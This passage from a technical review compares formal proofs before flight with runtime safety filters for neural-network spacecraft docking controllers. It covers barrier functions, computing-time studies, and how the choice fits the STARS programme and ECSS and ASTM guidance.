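- The filter can always find a suitable command. One newton of braking takes 0.083 m/s off the speed, or brings a slower deputy almost to rest. In the same second the limit falls by only about 0.001 m/s, and the orbital terms add less than 0.0005 m/s to the speed.

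By induction, a deputy that starts with this margin never breaks the limit, whatever the network commands. The argument is short because it doesn't involve the network, whereas a reachability proof has to bound 514 tanh units in every round. At the corner, this filter changes the sideways command from (1, −1) to about (1, −0.86) N.

Other limits may need a more careful treatment of the motion between samples. In their reachability analysis of the same spacecraft, Kresse and colleagues enclose the motion over short segments of each second. A proof about a filter could use the same calculation.

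### The main docking comparison

*Comparing Run Time Assurance Approaches for Safe Spacecraft Docking* tests four filters on a three-dimensional docking task. Two switch to a backup controller, and two change the original command as little as possible. Each type has an explicit version, which uses a formula for the safe states, and an implicit version, which simulates the backup controller for five seconds to check whether the deputy would stay safe.

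The equations, mass and thrust are the same as in the ARCH-COMP benchmark, but much else differs. The policy is an aggressive linear controller that ignores the limits, rather than a neural network. The speed limit has a slope of 4n instead of 2n, and the deputy starts 9.85 km from the chief.

| Filter | Behaviour near the limit | Relative computing time |
|---|---|---|
| Explicit switching | Holds the deputy on the limit | 1.00 |
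| Explicit optimisation | Acts early and stays below the limit | 3.25 |
| Implicit switching | Flips rapidly between the two controllers | 11.31 |
| Implicit optimisation | Looks the same as explicit optimisation | 13.33 |

The team concluded that all four filters assure safety. Their evidence is one plotted run per filter from a single starting state, with no count of violations, although they averaged computing times over 100 simulations. The simulator also moves the deputy in one-second Euler steps, so it would not reveal a violation between steps. The comparison shows that the filters can restrain a controller that ignores the limits, but it gives little evidence of how often they might fail.

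### Filters around trained policies

*Ablation Study of How Run Time Assurance Impacts the Training and Performance* provides better evidence about neural networks. The researchers trained policies with two layers of 64 tanh units on planar docking with the 2n speed limit, then flew them with and without a filter. The table shows the results for PPO and the explicit optimisation filter, with ten policies per row and 100 flights per policy in each condition. The last two columns are averages per flight.

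| Training | Docked with filter | Docked without | Steps the filter changed | Steps over the limit without filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No filter, no penalty | 61% | 37% | 320 of 496 | 126 of 288 |
| No filter, penalty for breaking the limit | 68% | 69% | 135 of 794 | 1 of 771 |
| Filter, no penalty | 96% | 23% | 288 of 327 | 127 of 137 |
| Filter, penalty when it acts | 93% | 80% | 199 of 512 | 153 of 391 |
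| Filter, learning from corrected commands | 0% | 0% | 321 of 321 | 21 of 21 |

The policies that docked most often had trained with the filter and depended on it. Without it, they broke the limit on nearly every step. A filter failure would therefore be much more serious for them than for a policy that rarely needs correcting. The policies trained with a penalty for breaking the limit were almost as safe without the filter, and adding it hardly changed how often they docked.

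The study counts violations only with the filter off, but the scores suggest that the filter did not hold the limit exactly. The policies trained with the filter and no penalty averaged −18.8 points per flight with the filter on. A flight loses at least 0.1 points for every step above the limit and can lose no more than a few points for anything else, so the average is consistent with about 200 steps slightly over the limit. The excess was probably small, since the flights took about as long as a deputy flying exactly on the limit would need. The one-second steps are a likely cause of the excess.

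In *Control Barrier Functions for Safe Free-Flying Robotic Spacecraft Operations*, Meinert, Stadler and colleagues (2026) use the same orbital equations to test a filter for a servicing spacecraft that captures a tumbling satellite. The filter keeps the spacecraft inside a cone-shaped approach corridor and outside a sphere around the target. Both limits are on position, which thrust affects only through velocity, so the barrier function has to allow for braking distance. The researchers add a small offset to account for discrete time steps, and report safe operation in simulations at various tumbling rates.

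Thorup and colleagues' filter relies on a safe set that they trained but did not prove safe. Their controller takes 16 milliseconds per step, compared with almost 13 seconds for an optimisation-based controller that docked less often.

### Computing time and delay

The flight computer has to finish the filter's calculation before the command is due. Dunlap, Hamilton and colleagues (2024), in *Space Processor Computation Time Analysis for Reinforcement Learning and Run Time Assurance*, timed filters for an inspection task that has the same form of speed limit and five other constraints. On a radiation-tolerant processor, their policy network, which has two hidden layers of 256 tanh units like the docking benchmark's, took about 0.025 milliseconds. The filters took longer:

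| Optimisation filter | Typical time | Slowest run |
|---|---|---|
| Explicit | 0.12 ms | 0.42 ms |
| Implicit, 20 s backup path in 1 s steps | 5.6 ms | 9.2 ms |
| Discrete-time, checking 1 s ahead | 4.2 ms | 17 s |

Only the discrete-time filter checks the state at the end of the step, but it is also the only one that misses its deadline. With other settings, some runs continued until the test stopped them at 60 seconds. Dunlap and colleagues attribute the delays to the general nonlinear solver and recommend the explicit filter instead.

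The docking task should not need such a solver, because the next state is a linear function of the thrust. The 64 directions that simplify the speed limit for a verification tool would therefore also turn the end-of-second condition into a quadratic program. Alternatively, the explicit filter could run more often than the policy. At ten checks per second, the sideways thrust at the tightest corner raises the speed by only about 0.0002 m/s before the next check.

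Even a short calculation delays the new command, and the old one keeps moving the deputy in the meantime. Ogri, Owolabi and colleagues designed a filter for linear systems that allows for this delay (*Compute-Constrained Safety Filters with Neuromorphic Event Triggering*, 2026). It starts each calculation early enough for the old command to remain safe until the new one takes over, and it requires the new command to meet a stricter condition so that the command is still safe when it takes effect. They prove that the filter works for any disturbance within a known bound, provided that the thrusters can always meet the stricter condition. In a simulated spacecraft approach, it needed fewer calculations than a filter that runs at fixed intervals.

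### What the guarantee depends on

The filter's guarantee depends on a correct model and an accurate state estimate. Subtracting 0.0071 m/s from h allows for velocity readings that are 0.005 m/s too low on each axis. This small margin is enough because the filter starts from a new measurement every second, so the error does not build up over 40 steps as it can in a reachability proof. Larger model errors, such as a wrong mass or a delayed thruster, need separate margins.

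The thrusters also have to be strong enough to hold the deputy to the benchmark's limit. Within 150 m of the chief, this never takes more than about 0.03 N, so a working 1 N thruster has ample reserve. But if a thruster sticks open, the filter may have no safe command to send.

The proof in *Comparing Run Time Assurance Approaches for Safe Spacecraft Docking* gets the thrust requirement wrong by comparing thrust in newtons with a required acceleration, without dividing by the 12 kg mass. At 10 km, its formula requires 0.286 m/s², but one thruster delivers only 0.083 m/s². The result still appears to hold because a separate cap of 10 m/s on each axis keeps the deputy from reaching speeds that would need so much braking.

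The optimisation must have a solution at every step. With the speed limit alone, braking is always a solution. With several limits, a command that satisfies one limit may violate another, so engineers have to prove that the limits are compatible or decide which takes priority. They also need a fallback in case the solver fails, such as steering the deputy onto a coasting ellipse around the chief.

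Finally, the deputy has to start inside the safe set. For the end-of-second filter, this set includes every state within 150 m of the chief, at any bearing, with a speed at least 0.0001 m/s below the limit. This covers far more starting states than the ARCH-COMP initial set, and the guarantee does not expire after 40 seconds. If the deputy starts above the limit, the original barrier condition makes the filter slow it down, but the deputy has already violated the limit.

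### Docking is not part of the guarantee

The filter does not guarantee docking, because it never acts on a deputy that stays at rest far from the chief. *Agentic AutoResearch for Space Autonomy* (2026) calls its docking filter "a soft assurance, not a guarantee", because a poor enough policy can still miss the dock. In that task, the deputy starts on the far side of a forbidden sphere from its docking point. A filter can keep the deputy out of the sphere, but the policy still has to find a way around it.

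A deputy that stays within the speed limit until it reaches the chief may still fail to dock successfully. In *Ablation Study of How Run Time Assurance Impacts the Training and Performance*, the speed limit at the edge of the docking zone is 0.241 m/s, above the 0.2 m/s allowed for entry, so a deputy flying at the limit counts as crashed. An engineer could add the stricter entry speed to the filter, but would first have to notice that the original limit allows faster entry.

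*Guaranteed Safe Spacecraft Docking with Control Barrier Functions* (Breeden and Panagou, 2021) presents a controller that stays safe and docks in finite time under any disturbance within a known bound. Breeden and Panagou could guarantee docking because they designed the controller that steers the deputy to the chief. A runtime filter leaves that steering to the network, so guaranteeing docking still requires a liveness proof for the network and filter together.

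## Choosing a proof, a filter or both

A mission team choosing between the two methods has to consider more than the safety guarantee. The table compares the methods using the best docking results for each.

| Question | Proof before flight | Runtime filter |
|---|---|---|
| States covered | The initial set, or all states with a low enough certificate value | All states within 150 m that are at least 0.0001 m/s below the speed limit |
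| Guaranteed docking | Yes for the Stanford policies, from rest within 11 m on each axis | No |
| Network size | Docking certificates exist for layers of 20 units | Irrelevant |
| Onboard computation | The network, plus certificates if the team chains policies | The network, the filter and a fallback in case the filter's solver fails |
| Effect on performance | None in flight, but the team may have to simplify or retrain the policy first | The filter changes some commands, and may change most of them |
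| Work after retraining | A new proof, which may fail | New performance tests |
| Wrong model | The guarantee lapses, and nothing on board detects it | Small errors last until the next measurement, and the team can allow for them |

To see the difference in the last row, suppose the deputy is 10% lighter than the engineers think, so each newton of thrust has more effect. A filter that lets the policy accelerate up to the limit predicts the new speed with an error of at most 0.013 m/s. It uses a new measurement a second later, and the team can allow for the error by subtracting 0.013 m/s from the margin. A proof for the wrong mass does not guarantee that this deputy will obey the limit, although it may still do so because the policy also reacts to new measurements.

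### The case for a proof

Only a proof can guarantee docking. Mandal and colleagues' first policy flew the deputy away from the chief, and a filter would have allowed this as long as the deputy obeyed the speed limit. The verifier found the fault before flight, when the researchers could train a new policy.

A proved policy also flies as the engineers trained it. In the ablation study, the filter changed most of the commands from the policies that docked most often. These changes did not ruin performance, but tests of the network alone would have poorly predicted how the spacecraft flew.

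A proof of a single policy adds no flight software, whereas a filter adds a component that can fail or miss a deadline.

### The case for a filter

The filter's safety argument does not involve the network, so it applies whether the policy has 20 units or 20 million. It also covers approaches from every side of the chief, which a proof for the ARCH-COMP initial set would not.

A filter's guarantee still holds after the network is retrained, whereas a proof must be repeated. Repeating it can be quick, as JuliaReach's docking proof takes about seven seconds. The greater risk is that the new network fails verification, which could delay a mission for an unknown time. With a filter, the team only needs to measure performance again. That step still matters because docking rates in the ablation study depended heavily on how the researchers had trained the policies, even with the same filter.

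### When the answers conflict

The choice depends heavily on whether the deputy can retry a failed docking. If it can back away and try again, a failure to dock wastes time and fuel, while a collision may end the mission, so a filter alone is reasonable. If the deputy has fuel for only one attempt, the guarantee of docking matters much more, and the team has a reason to accept a smaller network.

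A team may also want guaranteed docking from a large network that it retrains every week. Neither method can provide this, but the team could divide the flight by distance. The large policy would fly the approach under a filter, and a small, frozen policy with a certificate would fly the last few metres. As in the Stanford chains, the flight computer would time the handover using the certificate's value.

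This design guarantees docking only after the handover. The large policy might stop 50 m away and never reach the proved region. But the filter would still keep the deputy within the speed limit, which could give operators time to upload another policy or take control.

### What the STARS programme chose

The US Air Force Research Laboratory faced this choice in its three-year STARS programme, which developed learned controllers for satellites that inspect or service others. Hobbs and colleagues name four barriers to trusting such controllers: uncertainty, opaqueness, brittleness and inflexibility. They chose a runtime filter because it can enforce limits on a controller too complex to verify completely before flight. But they also asked whether they could verify the network's behaviour directly, so that safety would not depend on the filter, and this led to the work with Stanford on planar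 docking.

Hobbs and colleagues considered the result a major achievement, but said current methods were still limited to small observation and action spaces and relatively simple dynamics. The docking policy has four inputs and two outputs, and it controls a linear system. The programme's filter handles limits on temperature, battery charge and where sensors point, as well as on motion.

Additional state variables alone make direct verification harder. Dividing each variable's range into four parts gives 256 boxes for planar docking, which has four variables, but 67 million for a spacecraft model with 13 variables, including orientation and rotation.

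For short proofs, this judgement is now somewhat too pessimistic. In 2026, CORA and CROWN-Reach both verified a quadrotor with nonlinear dynamics and twelve state variables over a five-second horizon. But Sasaki and colleagues note that none of the competition's networks has more than a thousand neurons. The networks have at most twelve inputs, a number reached in an airplane benchmark whose controller several tools showed to be unsafe. The judgement still fits the evidence for proofs that cover the flight until docking, since the Stanford proofs cover only planar motion.

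The STARS team tested its learned controllers and filters on drones that imitate satellite motion and on processors suitable for space. The filters ran faster when the controller's command was already safe. Training a controller to obey the safety limits therefore reduces computing time even when a filter enforces them.

The prototype interface in STARS also lets an operator change a limit, switch it off or give it a different priority during the mission. This advantage of filters has little to do with neural networks. The filter can use a new value at once. An existing proof would still cover a looser speed limit, but a stricter one would need a new proof. Even with a filter, the deputy may take time to comply. If an operator lowers the limit from 0.2 to 0.1 m/s while the deputy is moving at 0.18 m/s, the deputy needs about a second of full braking.

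### A filter inside the verified loop

The two methods can also be combined. Collins Aerospace's *Run Time Assurance Architecture for Learning Enabled Systems* (2020) proposes surrounding a learned component with monitors and a safe alternative, and ideally formally verifying that architecture. The learned component may still behave unexpectedly, but the rest of the system keeps this from affecting safety.

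For docking, a team could go further and verify the policy and the filter together. If φ is the filter, the closed loop becomes

$$s_{k+1} = A\,s_k + B\,\varphi\bigl(s_k, \pi(s_k)\bigr)$$

The filter's safety argument already shows that the speed limit holds, so a reachability tool can remove every state above the limit from its enclosures. This would stop the enclosures from growing uncontrollably. Engineers could then use the tool mainly to check whether the deputy makes progress towards the chief.

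It would still have to bound the filter's output, which is the solution of an optimisation problem. This is manageable if the conditions on the thrust are linear. With 64 directions for the speed limit, a linear bound on the distance and four thrust limits, there are 68 conditions. The solution is then a piecewise linear function of the state and the policy's command. Because thrust has two components, at most two conditions determine the answer, so the function has no more than

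$$1 + 68 + \binom{68}{2} = 2347$$

pieces. A complete verifier such as Marabou could in principle handle this function together with a ReLU policy.

A simpler option is to choose a filter that never acts where a docking proof applies. The Stanford proofs guarantee that the policy obeys the speed limit at every sample. If the team repeated them with the limit lowered by 0.0001 m/s, a filter that checks the state at the end of each second would pass all the policy's commands unchanged, so the docking proof would also hold with the filter in place. The 0.0001 m/s margin would cover the motion between samples, which the original proofs leave out.

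The docking proof may no longer hold if a filter acts early, because the deputy then follows a path that the proof does not cover. The barrier condition in the earlier examples lets the margin shrink by at most 10% per second. When the deputy is 10 m from the chief and has just started moving, this limits thrust in the direction of travel to about a quarter of a newton. If the policy commands more, the filter changes the command even though the deputy is far below the speed limit.

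### A region where the filter should never act

A proof about safety alone can also support a filter. JuliaReach's 2026 proof covers a quarter of the benchmark's initial set, and its guarantee lasts only 40 seconds. The flight computer could check every second whether the deputy is in this proved set, and start a 40-second timer each time it is. While the timer runs, the policy should obey the speed limit without the filter's help. If the filter changes a command, the computer must cancel the timer and not start it again until the deputy is back in the set.

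Without a proof, an intervention during those 40 seconds could mean either that the policy made a mistake or that the spacecraft differs from its model. A proof would make the policy an unlikely cause, so the team should look for a sensor error, a weak thruster or the wrong network file. This reasoning holds only if the proof and the filter use the same condition. JuliaReach would have to prove the limit with the filter's extra 0.0001 m/s included, and the filter would have to be the type that checks the end of each second.

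The timer could also help when the filter's solver misses a deadline. The computer could send the policy's command unchanged for as long as the proof applied. Even the 17-second delay that Dunlap and colleagues measured would fit within a 40-second period that had just started.

The guarantee could last longer than 40 seconds, because the 40-second period restarts every second while the deputy remains in the proved set. Crossing the square diagonally at just under 0.14 m/s per axis takes more than four minutes. But a policy trained to dock quickly will probably exceed that speed much sooner, and the guarantee then ends 40 seconds later. At that point the deputy is still at least 83 m from the chief and has about five more minutes to fly, even at the speed limit.

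ECSS's *Machine learning handbook* (2024), a guide for European space projects, gives satellite docking as an example in which a filter, which it calls a *safety cage*, is needed only close to the target. For the speed limit here, switching the filter on late would be risky without other evidence. A deputy moving at 0.5 m/s when it is 20 m from the chief is at twice the limit and needs about three seconds of full braking to comply. A proof for the earlier part of the approach could show that the deputy arrives slowly enough, but JuliaReach's proof ends too far from the chief to show this.

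The Stanford chains of policies already use proved regions to control what happens in flight, but all their policies are proved, and they do not include a filter for an unproved policy.

### What current guidance accepts

The clearest support for filters comes from aviation. ASTM's *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Behavior of Aircraft Systems* (2021) accepts run-time assurance as an alternative to assuring a complex function at design time. The system has a safety monitor, a recovery function and a switch between the recovery function and the complex one. These parts must meet the assurance level required by a safety assessment, so developers must provide the evidence for the filter instead of the network. The standard's examples include a machine-learning autopilot.

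ASTM also allows engineers to upgrade the complex function after certification with few changes to the approval, which suits a policy they expect to retrain. But ASTM developed the practice for unmanned aircraft. Its scope mentions possible uses in crewed aircraft and aviation ground systems, but not spacecraft. A spacecraft team could borrow the architecture, but could not assume that following the practice would satisfy its space agency. The optimisation filter also fits the architecture less well than a switching filter, because it alters a command instead of handing control to a recovery function.

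European spacecraft have their own standards from ECSS, a joint effort of the European Space Agency (ESA), national agencies and industry. The ECSS software standard, revised in April 2025, applies to software on spacecraft, with adjustments for each project (ECSS, 2025). The ECSS machine learning handbook is only guidance, and it concentrates on supervised and unsupervised learning, so it does not fully address a policy trained by reinforcement learning.

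ECSS recommends weighing formal methods against a safety cage, since neither is always simpler. A successful proof avoids the extra hardware and software that a cage needs. But ECSS advises using formal methods with care and confirming their results with tests on sampled inputs. It also warns that verification becomes difficult even for shallow networks. That warning is too broad for the tools of 2026, but it still applies to the docking benchmark.

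The handbook's rules on how critical a piece of software is give the filter a more concrete advantage. They depend on the worst consequence of a failure and on whether something else can compensate for it. In an example about orbital rendezvous, ECSS treats a collision as catastrophic. If a policy's failure could cause such a collision, the rules lead to these categories:

| Design | Category of the policy | Covered by the handbook |
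|---|---|---|
| Policy with no compensating provision | A, the most critical | No |
| Policy with a suitable software filter | B | Yes, and the filter itself is category A |

Hardware and operational procedures can also serve as compensating provisions, but a mathematical proof is not listed as one. A policy that flew with only a proof would therefore stay in category A, which the handbook does not cover, however strong the proof. The filter would need the strictest software assurance, which is more realistic for a short conventional program than for a neural network. If a collision would cause major damage but not a catastrophe, the unfiltered policy would be in category B, which the handbook does cover.

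ECSS also advises against using one machine-learning component to protect against another. The advice is sensible for safe sets that engineers have trained but not proved. Taken literally, it also applies to the Stanford certificates, which are neural networks with proofs. A team that wanted to use one as a safety monitor would have to explain why the proof removes the objection.

ECSS expects future verification methods to let some networks operate without a cage. An ESA project intended to help extend the handbook developed a verification framework and applied it to telemetry anomalies, vision-based navigation and Earth observation. It did not apply the framework to a control policy. In late 2025, ECSS (2025) listed a standard for machine-learning software, including its verification and validation, among those in production or planned.
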